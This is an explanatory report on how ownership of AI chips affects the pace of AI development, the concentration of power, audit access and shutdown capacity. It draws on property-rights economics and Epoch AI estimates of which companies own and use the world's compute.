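# How compute ownership affects the speed and controllability of AI development

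## What it means to own compute

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips in data centres. Each chip has an owner, such as a cloud company, a state-backed firm, a university or, occasionally, the AI developer itself. Owners can often decide who gets to build a large model, who may look at the work in progress and who can switch the model off. Lenders, customers, legislators and the officials who grant export licences also have some say, and people can easily mistake their powers for the owner's.

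### Chips, clusters and the limit on progress

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple arithmetic operations in parallel. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which chipmakers first designed to draw images on screens. AI developers need far more computing power than one chip provides, so companies connect thousands of chips with fast networking to form a cluster. They house the cluster in a data centre, which supplies electricity and cooling.

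Clusters are used for training and inference. In training, software processes a large body of data and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside it, until the outputs improve. In inference, the finished model answers requests. A training run takes far more computation than any one answer, but popular products give billions of answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute already went to inference. It also estimated that a single running copy of a model needs perhaps a few dozen chips, so a deployed model can run in many places at once, while a large training run mostly occupies one.

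Chips limit progress because more computation fairly dependably produces more capable models. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, which state that a given design's prediction error falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers increase computation, data and model size. Developers responded by spending more on computation. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months after 2010, according to Sastry and colleagues, while the computation a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of leading machines grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The largest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus cluster, had 200,000 chips, used about $7 billion of hardware and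 drew 300 megawatts of power.

The amount of compute a developer has is a soft limit on what it can do, because better algorithms get more ability from the same chips and some specialised systems do impressive work with very little compute. But unlike an idea or a dataset, a chip can serve only one lab at a time. A developer without enough chips has to leave experiments undone, however good its ideas are.

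Because chips differ in capacity, analysts need a common unit. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of chip owners, uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch converts other chips to H100e by dividing their peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. Google's TPUv7 equals about 2.3 H100e, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The unit leaves out memory and networking, which also affect how well a cluster trains a model, so it is better for adding up a company's total than for comparing two machines.

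### A bundle of rights and the people who hold them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) treats private ownership as a bundle of rights that can vary from case to case, although in everyday speech a person either owns a thing or does not. Some theorists hold instead that ownership is a single relation between a person and a thing. Even theorists who accept the bundle view usually consider the right to exclude other people the most important part of ownership.

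Ownership of compute can be divided into the rights to use the chips, exclude others from them, inspect what is running, stop it, and sell. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, similarly divided rights over fisheries into access, withdrawal (taking the fish), management, exclusion, and alienation, which is the power to sell or lease the management and exclusion rights. They call Alaskan salmon fishers, who can transfer their permits but have no direct part in making the rules, authorised users. A Turkish co-operative that leases a lagoon from the government is a proprietor, one rung below an owner, because it keeps intruders out but cannot sell its powers over the lagoon. A start-up renting a few cloud chips by the hour is in the salmon fishers' position, while a lab with a long, exclusive lease on a whole data centre is more like the co-operative.

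For a typical AI data centre the rights fall out roughly as follows.

| Party | What it can usually do | What usually limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (holds title to the chips) | Use them, choose tenants, sell, decide whatever no contract or law covers | Leases it has signed, lenders, regulation |
| Operator (runs the data centre) | Watch power use and network traffic, and cut either | The owner's instructions and the tenants' contracts |
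| Tenant (rents capacity) | Run its own work, see all of it, stop it | Depends on the owner and operator for access; cannot sell the chips |
| Financier (lends against the chips) | Block a sale; seize and sell the chips after a default | Little say in daily use while the borrower pays |
| Licensing government (grants export licences) | Forbid a shipment, or attach conditions about users and inspection | Has no switch inside the building |

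The owner and operator are often the same company, and legal ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI warns that chips it assigns to a technology company may belong partly to a data-centre developer or to outside investors through a joint venture, as with some of xAI's sites. It also warns that a company may pledge a wholly owned cluster as collateral for its debts. Epoch defines ownership informally and counts rented chips under the cloud company's name. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers of the most capable models, rented the vast majority of their compute as of early 2026, so they hardly appear as owners in Epoch's count.

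### Four regimes, four outcomes

An ownership regime is the arrangement that settles who owns AI chips, who operates them and on what terms others use them. Four regimes cover most of the world's AI compute:

- Large private clouds. The hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and sometimes Oracle) own chips, use many of them in-house and, except for Meta, rent out the rest.
- State-owned or state-backed clusters. A government holds title, or it finances or directs the company that does.
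- Public research compute. Public money provides capacity to researchers, small firms or public bodies.
- Rental markets. Neoclouds, which are newer and smaller cloud companies, mainly rent out AI chips to whoever will pay.

The categories of ownership are not clear-cut. According to Epoch AI, companies rather than states appear to own most of the projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". Public research machines are also hard to classify. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes market, state and commons as ways to govern AI resources, and counts America's National AI Research Resource and Europe's EuroHPC as commons because they pool capacity for broad access. That label seems generous, because the paper says a commons differs from a firm or a regulator in letting the people who live under the rules help to change them, and a researcher who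 applies for machine time is mostly an authorised user.

Four outcomes indicate how an ownership regime affects AI development. One is pace, meaning how quickly capability advances, and a workable proxy is the yearly growth of the leading clusters. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year and the leading public ones 1.9-fold. Over five years, that compounds to roughly 140-fold against 25-fold. Companies also had far more money to spend, so the gap does not measure the effect of ownership alone.

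Concentration of power is easier to measure, as the share of all H100e that the few largest owners hold. Audit access is an outsider's ability to check what someone is training or running on a set of chips. An inspector might learn only the number of chips, or also the tenant's name, the size of each job, or the model itself. Shutdown capacity is the practical and legal ability to stop a training run or a deployed model. Its natural measures are the number of parties that must agree and the time between the order and the halt.

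### Who decides what the contract left out

Ownership matters here because a lease cannot, in practice, give a tenant every protection an owner has. Grossman and Hart (1986) explained in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* that nobody can foresee and describe every situation in advance. Contracts therefore assign some specific rights, and the owner of the asset keeps all the others, which Grossman and Hart call residual rights of control. In their example, a publisher has ordered a fixed number of copies from a printer, and new information then makes another print run profitable. Because the contract has no clause about another run, the owner of the printing press decides whether it happens.

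Residual control is the control that remains after excluding what the owner has signed away and what a government has taken. When one party gains more of it, another loses some, which reduces the losing party's incentive to invest.

Grossman and Hart assumed that a company can audit an outside supplier as thoroughly as its own subsidiary. They conceded in a footnote that the right to audit might sometimes be a residual right, in which case what people can find out depends on who owns what. That possibility may be more relevant to AI data centres than their original assumption.

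In *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, Hart and Moore (1990) defined ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset, and showed how much bargaining power that right gives the owner. Suppose a yacht's chef could spend 100 learning a cuisine that is worth 240, but only to one rich customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later have to bargain with both the skipper and the customer and can expect a third of the 240. That is 80, less than the cost of learning, so the chef doesn't learn. If the customer owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the customer and can expect 120, so learning is worthwhile.

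The same arithmetic applies to rented chips. Suppose a company could spend 100 adapting its software to a landlord's cluster, for a gain of 180. The work is worth doing, since it creates 80 more than it costs. But the adapted software is useless anywhere else, so the landlord can demand half the gain to renew the lease. The company would then keep only 90 after spending 100. If it expects this, it won't do the work, and the net gain of 80 is lost. Economists call this a hold-up. If the company owned the chips, it would keep the whole 180 and go ahead.

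With an even split, a tenant turns down every project whose gain is less than twice its cost. The tenant does worse if the chips and the building belong to different companies that can each block access, because a three-way split leaves the tenant 60. Hart and Moore concluded that assets that are useless without each other should have a single owner.

In practice, companies that rent compute can reduce their dependence on its owner by writing portable software, getting rival providers to compete for their business, or fixing the renewal price years ahead. Schlager and Ostrom found that proprietors, who can manage a fishery and keep others out but cannot sell those rights, often have enough incentive to make long-term investments. A secure lease may therefore provide many of the benefits of ownership. The owner's incentives matter too, since a company that expects to lose control of its data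 centres has less reason to build another.

Hart and Moore point out that some hold-up can be useful where people would otherwise invest too much, because it brings them closer to the right amount. Somebody who thinks AI is moving too fast might therefore welcome the tenant's reluctance to invest. But hold-up would be an imprecise way to slow AI development, because the tenant has just as much reason to hesitate over safety tools that work only on that cluster.

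### What private owners neglect

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, used the same theory to ask when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a private owner. Their main case was prisons. A manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into raising quality. Cost-cutting saves *c(e)* but does damage *b(e)* to quality, of a kind that no contract can rule out because nobody can specify it well enough. Quality work adds *β(i)*. The three possible aims are then:

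- for society: *c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i*
- for a private owner: *c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i*
- for a public employee: *(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i*

The private owner's calculation leaves out the damage *b(e)* because the owner can cut costs without approval and the government bears the harm. The factor of one half appears because the owner has to bargain with the government to be paid for any improvement. The public employee takes the damage into account, but needs approval for every change and is partly replaceable (λ runs from 0 to 1 and is low when a successor could easily take over), so the employee has little reason to put effort into cutting costs or making improvements.

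In the model, private owners always have lower costs than public ones, but they cut costs more than is best for society. They also have at least as much reason as public employees to improve quality, so whether overall quality is worse depends on the service. The model supports private garbage collection and public prisons.

In a data centre, the quality at risk might be security against theft of model weights, or records that an auditor could use. A customer can write chip counts and uptime into a contract more easily than willingness to help an inspector. The comparison with prisons is imperfect, however, because most cloud customers are companies that can switch providers, and Hart and colleagues accept that such competition disciplines private owners. It protects only the qualities that customers notice and care about, and the people an unsafe model might harm are mostly not the customers.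 Hart and colleagues also assume, in their basic model, that the official serves the public. They expect corrupt officials to privatise too much, and officials who owe favours to public-sector unions to privatise too little.

They remark in passing that a government can dismiss a general it suspects of treason at once, but with a private army it would have to wait for a clear breach of contract, perhaps until too late. By the same reasoning, a state could halt a worrying training run on suspicion if it owned the cluster, but would need a contract clause or a law if it rented one. They also note that the right to use a facility may matter more than legal ownership. A company that runs a government-owned prison under a franchise has residual control until the franchise ends, and a lab with a ten-year lease on a cluster might, for practical purposes, have the same control until its lease ends.

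### Why chips are easier to control than software

All of this assumes that owners can enforce their rights. *Assets, Attributes, and Ownership*, a paper from Copenhagen Business School, criticises the theory for this assumption. It argues that full ownership is a problematic idea because assets have many attributes, and measuring and policing them costs money. How much this criticism matters for compute depends on which right is at stake. Sastry and colleagues say compute is governable because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

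Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of chips, big buildings, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. An owner could still hide one underground or inside another industrial plant, and training spread over many sites would be harder to spot. Satellite images can't identify the models inside a building, so an inspector needs the owner's records or the tenant's co-operation. This makes inspection the hardest of the rights to enforce.

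Whoever has physical possession of a chip can easily stop others from using it by disconnecting it from the network or the power supply. Data, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, chip owners cannot recall them, and each can only refuse to run the model on its own machines.

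People can measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by their rated speed, but they can't measure a research team's talent in a comparable way. A regulator can use the compute measurement to work out what a cluster could train, but not what anyone has trained on it.

Concentration in the AI chip supply chain gives power over compute to people who may not own any data centres. A handful of companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires, and one company makes the large majority of the most advanced chips. A government with authority over any of these firms can decide who gets to own compute. The United States did this in October 2022, when it prohibited sales of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations.

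## Who owns the world's AI chips and who uses them

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they buy, so every figure for who owns the world's compute is an estimate. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A list of the largest users would look quite different, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent their compute and three of the five big owners have no leading lab of their own.

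### Counting chips and finding their owners

The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at about 1,299 trillion, so it counts as 0.66 H100e, and the 700,000 or so Trainium2 chips at Amazon's Indiana campus come to a little under half a million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses the 16-bit rate instead. These ratings are theoretical speeds, and useful output can grow much faster than rated compute. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its rated compute grew 2.6-fold.

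Nvidia makes most of the world's AI compute, so the main problem is working out who bought its chips. Nvidia tells investors that its largest four or five customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI splits that half using analysts' estimates, which gave Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024, Meta 11%, and Amazon and Google 8% each. It then checks the results against each company's capital spending. It raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025 because, at a constant 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's fast-growing budget.

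Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other customers. If they make up a share *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*)/(1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar. With *h* at one half and *d* between 5% and 10%, this adds 3% to 6% to their chip counts.

Epoch AI uses different methods for other owners. For CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, it relies on the power capacity that the company publishes. CoreWeave added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. Epoch AI used that ratio, with higher figures for newer chips, to estimate that CoreWeave owned about 850,000 H100e at the end of 2025. It assigns all of Huawei's chips to the "China" category, and it counts the chips that Google and Amazon design as owned by those companies. That last rule may not hold for much longer, because Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs,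 plans to sell some of them directly to customers such as Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, two-fifths of everything Google owned nine months earlier.

Errors in this kind of estimate can be large. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice, which had inflated the world total by about a million H100e, or 5%. A correction of that size moves the hyperscalers' share by about three percentage points. Epoch AI's earlier estimate had that share rising from about 60% to about two-thirds. Both versions show an increase since early 2024, so the increase is more trustworthy than the exact level.

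The owner data also contains very little information about states. Its "China" category covers companies based in mainland China, which own just over 5% of world compute, but not the Chinese government. "Sovereign AI" projects, which are mostly owned by companies, brought in about 15% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, mainly from customers in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Epoch AI cannot break down about a quarter of installed Nvidia compute by owner, and neoclouds may hold most of that quarter.

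American hyperscalers often build data centers abroad, so a chip's location can differ from its owner's country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

### The shift from public to private clusters

The best source on the split between private and public owners is a separate dataset of individual clusters compiled by Pilz and colleagues. Epoch AI reports that the private share of capacity in this dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Total private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year, while total public capacity grew 1.8-fold.

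Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, or about 19-fold in five years, but it lost most of its share of the total because private capacity grew 2.7-fold a year. The ratio of private to public capacity therefore rose by half every year (2.7 divided by 1.8 is 1.5). Starting at 40 to 60, the ratio would pass five to one in five years. Pilz and colleagues found roughly that ratio in 2025, with about 80% of capacity privately owned, 15% publicly owned and the rest mixed.

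In these figures, a cluster counts as private if a company owns it, and as public if a government body or a university does. It counts as mixed if it has owners from both sectors, or if a private project gets more than 25% of its funding from a government. A company that takes orders from a ministry, or gets a fifth of its money from one, therefore counts as private. The figures are good evidence that companies legally own most clusters, but much weaker evidence that governments have little influence over them.

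The dataset's other weakness is that it covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity. It includes about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and a single large addition can change the shares noticeably. But governments publicise their machines more readily than companies do, so the missing clusters are probably private, and the real shift towards private ownership may have been larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a newer survey of individual sites, covered an estimated 44% of world compute by September 2026.

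Bigger private clusters led fairly directly to bigger models. Pilz and colleagues calculated that the performance of the largest company-owned machines grew 3.0-fold a year, measured in the fastest number format their chips supported. Companies also made their largest training runs 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth in the computation used to train the largest models.

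### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much compute five leading labs used for research, training and inference at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Lab | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
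| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceXAI and outside investors |

The evidence is much better for some rows than for others. OpenAI has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts those figures into chips using Nvidia's sales mix, and gets nearly the same answer (1.64 million H100e) from OpenAI's reported cloud bill. The Anthropic figure depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's guess is not ideal evidence, but it is consistent with the half a million or more H100e that Anthropic was probably using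 at Amazon's sites alone.

For DeepMind and Meta, the estimate starts with the parent company's chips, subtracts those not yet running, and multiplies the remainder by the lab's share. Neither parent publishes that share, so OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is quite uncertain. Meta also needs chips to choose the posts and advertisements shown on its platforms, and its lab could have had anything from a third to four-fifths of the company's operating compute.

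Even the word "use" is ambiguous. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI cannot move those chips to research. Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total, although they might increase it by up to 25%. It includes the equivalent chips in Anthropic's total, where they make up roughly a tenth, because Anthropic pays for them.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concluded that these five labs together probably had less than half of the world's compute at the end of 2025. Their share depends on how many chips were running. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by then. If installation takes three months, about 16 million of those were in operation, and if it takes six, about 12 million were.

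The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of 16 million but 51% of 12 million. The 51% figure is too high because a longer delay would also mean fewer working chips at Google and Meta, which would lower the estimates for their labs. "Probably under half" therefore seems right. Recommendation systems, smaller language-model developers, openly published models, and work in fields such as biology and robotics probably use much of the rest.

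The five largest owners held about 70% of the world's compute, while the five best-equipped labs used perhaps 40%. Only Google and Meta are on both lists. A new developer would have to rent chips from one of a small number of companies, several of which have labs or favoured tenants of their own, even though most of the world's chips are outside the leading labs. A lab that rents chips decides what to train on them until its contract ends, when the owner decides who gets the capacity next.

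### How long the labs can outgrow the supply

OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock about tripled in 2025. A lab that starts with a small share can keep growing faster than the total by taking a larger part of each year's new chips or by taking over chips that others were using. Epoch AI calls the remaining room to do this "headroom" and illustrates it with two labs that start with 20% of world compute. This is close to the real position of OpenAI and Anthropic, which together had about 15% to 20% at the end of 2025.

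If the labs' compute quadruples each year while the total triples, their share after *t* years is

*s(t)* = 20% × (4/3)*ᵗ*

The labs' share doubles from 20% to 40% when (4/3)ᵗ = 2, which takes ln 2 / ln(4/3), or 2.4 years. It doubles again to 80% after another 2.4 years, or about 4.8 years in total. The table sets the world's starting stock at 100.

| Year | World total | Two labs | Labs' share of total | Labs' share of that year's new chips |
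|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | – |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

In the sixth year the labs would need more compute than exists, so the two growth rates cannot both last.

Small changes in the assumed growth rates greatly change how soon the labs' share doubles. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but Li's figure for the most recent year is 2.6-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If total capacity grows 2.6-fold a year and the labs' compute still quadruples, their share doubles in 1.6 years instead of 2.4. If the labs' compute only triples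 each year, doubling takes 4.8 years.

Recent spending suggests growth between those two cases, or a little faster. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You reported that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. He also reported that OpenAI's spending was tripling each year. Chips get cheaper for the same performance, so compute tends to grow somewhat faster than spending.

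Dylan Patel, founder of the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the two labs to take half of all new capacity by the end of 2027 and to control most of the world's usable AI compute by 2028. That is about a year earlier than the table shows. The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 reported the forecast in *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, whose title says that most of the world's AI compute will "belong" to two companies. "Be controlled by" would be more accurate, because both labs rent their compute.

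AI labs can increase their compute by taking a larger share of the world's total, but only until they have all of it. Going from a fifth to all of it would multiply their compute by five, which is about fourteen months of growth at their current rate of fourfold a year. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that keeping up fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, and thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. AI could still progress if spending stayed flat, because that spending would add chips for years and researchers can train new models on the compute they already have.

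The labs may not get all of the headroom either, because long-term contracts already commit much of the world's cloud capacity. A lab that wants that capacity before a contract ends has to buy out the existing customer. Such transfers can happen, as with Colossus 1, which Epoch AI now lists as owned by SpaceXAI and used by Anthropic.

The effect on concentration depends on whether shares or quantities matter more. By year five of the example, everyone outside the two labs has only 16% of the world's compute, but almost 50 times as much as they had at the start. A university could run far larger experiments than before and still fall further behind the leading models. Ownership could become less concentrated even while two tenants use a growing share of the capacity. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's sales grew fastest among customers outside its top five, which would spread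 ownership more widely if that continued.

### Why growth rates do not settle the question of speed

Both sectors benefit when chips improve, so private clusters must have grown faster mostly because their budgets grew faster. This does not show that private ownership makes AI develop faster.

Pilz and colleagues attribute the growth mainly to a surge in investment. In 2019 the largest machines were government supercomputers that served many branches of science, such as Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Companies then began to train models they could sell. Better models attracted users and investors, and the investors' money paid for larger clusters. Meanwhile, governments increased their supercomputer budgets only slowly, and had no comparable revenue to justify spending more.

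Ownership may explain part of that difference in budgets. A company can borrow against a cluster it owns and keep the income from it, while a public laboratory usually has to ask for more money. Causation could also run the other way, if companies bought chips because they expected fast growth. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare public and private owners with similar budgets and commercial aims.

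The user data also suggests that a lab can grow quickly without owning its chips. OpenAI's compute increased about 17-fold in two years, although OpenAI owned very little of it. SpaceXAI owned most of the compute it used and had the least of the five labs. Five labs are too few to show that renting is faster, but OpenAI's growth shows that the hold-up problem has not kept labs that rent from expanding. Private money still paid for the chips OpenAI rented, through Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

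## Google, Microsoft and Amazon as owners and landlords

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent chips to leading AI labs while running labs of their own. Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor-processing units (TPUs), which Epoch AI estimates made up almost 4 million of its roughly 5 million H100e. Its lab, Google DeepMind, competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, all of which have signed cloud deals with Google. According to Epoch AI, the in-house labs at Microsoft and Amazon appear to be much less advanced, so those two companies matter here mostly because they rent chips to other labs.

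### How Google divides its chips

Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud. Epoch AI points out that this half includes compute for businesses that pay to use Gemini, Google's own model, as well as for outsiders who rent chips. DeepMind shares the other half with products such as Search and the systems that choose ads.

If Google had about 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, Cloud's half was 2 million. Epoch AI's median estimate for DeepMind was 1.6 million, including the chips that run Gemini for Cloud's customers. If those chips took 300,000 H100e of Cloud's half, DeepMind had 1.3 million from the other half, Search and the other products had 700,000, and Cloud had 1.7 million for everyone else. This calculation is rough and the 300,000 is only illustrative, but on any plausible figure Google was renting out about as much compute as its own lab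 was using.

Google can move chips between these uses fairly easily because its own products run on the same infrastructure as Google Cloud, so management decides how to divide them. Cloud's chief executive stressed the shared infrastructure around the time of Stratechery's *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*. In *Building for our AI future*, a 2024 note to staff, Pichai gave "smarter compute allocation" as one reason for merging the company's machine-learning infrastructure teams.

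Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and its parent company Alphabet, has since told investors that frontier development comes first when Google allocates its chips (Haranas, 2026, *Google CEO On Gemini 4, Allocating TPUs, AI Models And Gemini Enterprise*). After that, Google mainly uses them to serve its own models to consumers and businesses. When customers want bare infrastructure, Google increasingly tries to put TPUs in their data centres or in someone else's, as in a project with the investment firm Blackstone.

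In October 2026 Pichai went further and acknowledged that DeepMind's priority for capacity can limit Cloud's sales in the near term, according to EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026). He had moved some compute from Cloud to frontier research, and said customers would find it extremely difficult to secure capacity for 2027. One reason is that a data centre takes two to three years to go from decision to operation, according to 每经网's *谷歌CEO：公司正牺牲云业务短期收入支持前沿AI研发* (2026).

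Not everyone believes that DeepMind wins these contests, and a stated priority doesn't show how many chips each side got. SemiAnalysis' *Gemini is cooked but GCP is cooking* concluded in August 2026 that Cloud had won the fight for chips and that DeepMind had no chance of leading the field again. The second claim was premature at best, because Google released Gemini 4 Argon by late September. But Cloud doesn't seem short of chips, since its revenue more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*).

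The same shortage limits which ideas people inside DeepMind get to try. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the researcher Andrew Dai left to found a start-up after deciding that he would never get enough compute at Google to improve how models understand images. Dai also recalled that a large training run in 2024 had made Google pause some research projects for about a quarter, and that some people abandoned their work. Another former researcher, Anna Goldie, said Google had offered her more compute to stay, and that she later found about as much outside. Google replied that it has a rigorous process for balancing the needs of current customers and users against long-term research.

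A long lease can protect a project better than working for the owner does, at least if the project is not the owner's favourite. Google has residual control over its TPUs, but a researcher at Google has no contract with the company for chips, while an outside customer does. Dai told Bloomberg that a start-up that pays for a year of compute knows it will get it. This is a little surprising given the theory of ownership, in which the owner's side is the safe one.

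Customers without guaranteed capacity fare worse. *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google limited Meta's use of Gemini in June 2026 because demand exceeded what its chips could supply, and that Meta told its staff to economise. Meta was buying access to Gemini rather than renting Google's chips.

### Cash, debt and custom chips

Alphabet spent about $91 billion on property and equipment in 2025, judging from the quarterly figures and growth rates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). It spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and planned to spend $195–205 billion over the full year. Gerut gives an expected figure of $300 billion for 2027. Most of the increase goes to AI, though some of the total spending does not.

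Amazon reported about $131 billion in capital spending for 2025, and in February 2026 told investors to expect about $200 billion for 2026. Microsoft's quarterly reports add up to about $118 billion for calendar 2025, including data centres and equipment it holds on long finance leases. Microsoft also rents chips from other companies, and the late arrival of some of them seems to be part of the reason its spending in the third quarter of 2026 fell short of $50 billion.

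These companies could start building early because they already had profitable businesses. Search and YouTube brought in enough cash for Alphabet to build data centres without approval from a bank or a legislature. That advantage has begun to run out. Over the first nine months of 2026, Alphabet's operations generated $127 billion, slightly less than it spent on property and equipment. In the third quarter, the spending equalled 121% of operating cash flow. Rijo found that Alphabet made up the difference with $28.7 billion of new debt and $12.4 billion of new shares, after raising $84.8 billion from shareholders in June.

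So Google now depends on outside investors in a way it did not in 2024, and their patience is one of the limits on how fast it can grow. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% in the hours after it published these results. But Alphabet could not easily slow down, because it has $1.08 trillion in commitments that run past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

Custom chips also make a company less dependent on Nvidia. Nvidia keeps roughly three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so a company that buys an Nvidia chip pays about four times what the chip costs to make. Google pays a margin to Broadcom, its partner on the TPU, but presumably a smaller one. Google can also decide how many TPUs to order instead of waiting for Nvidia to allocate chips among its customers. But TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips still depend on the same few factories as Nvidia's chips.

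Google has begun to sell complete TPU systems as well as rent them, and Rijo noted that its inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months. Google did not explain the rise, though stock awaiting sale would be an obvious cause. Google gives up more control by selling TPUs than by leasing them, because it can decline to renew a lease, whereas the buyer of a TPU decides what to run on it.

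Very little of this speed comes from ownership itself, since advertising revenue would have paid for rented chips just as well. Ownership did add the freedom to design the chip, the building and the software together, as Hart and Moore's theory would suggest.

### Investment in exchange for cloud spending

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. It invested much more from 2023, bringing its total commitment to about $13 billion by 2025. The arrangement suited both sides at first. OpenAI most needed chips, which it could not afford, while Microsoft wanted a demanding customer for its Azure cloud and the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products.

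Exclusivity meant that OpenAI could grow only as fast as Microsoft was willing to build. In January 2025 the two companies replaced exclusivity with a right of first refusal, which let OpenAI take new capacity elsewhere only after Microsoft had the chance to supply it. On the same day, OpenAI announced Stargate, its data-centre venture with Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up this right too. It received a stake of about 27% in OpenAI's restructured company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

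The one exclusive right Microsoft had kept in that deal was to host the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. By May 2026 it had lost that exclusivity too. Amazon's Bedrock service was by then also hosting OpenAI models, Epoch AI noted, and OpenAI had signed compute deals with both Google and Amazon.

Anthropic has never depended on a single compute provider. Amazon invested $8 billion in 2023 and 2024 and became its main cloud and training partner, but Google was also investing and supplying chips over the same period. Later deals followed the same pattern on a larger scale. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, Microsoft agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion, while Anthropic committed to spend $30 billion on Azure, and in April 2026 Amazon added $5 billion, with up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met certain milestones. *Anthropic's Series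 H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026) reported that Amazon also agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity.

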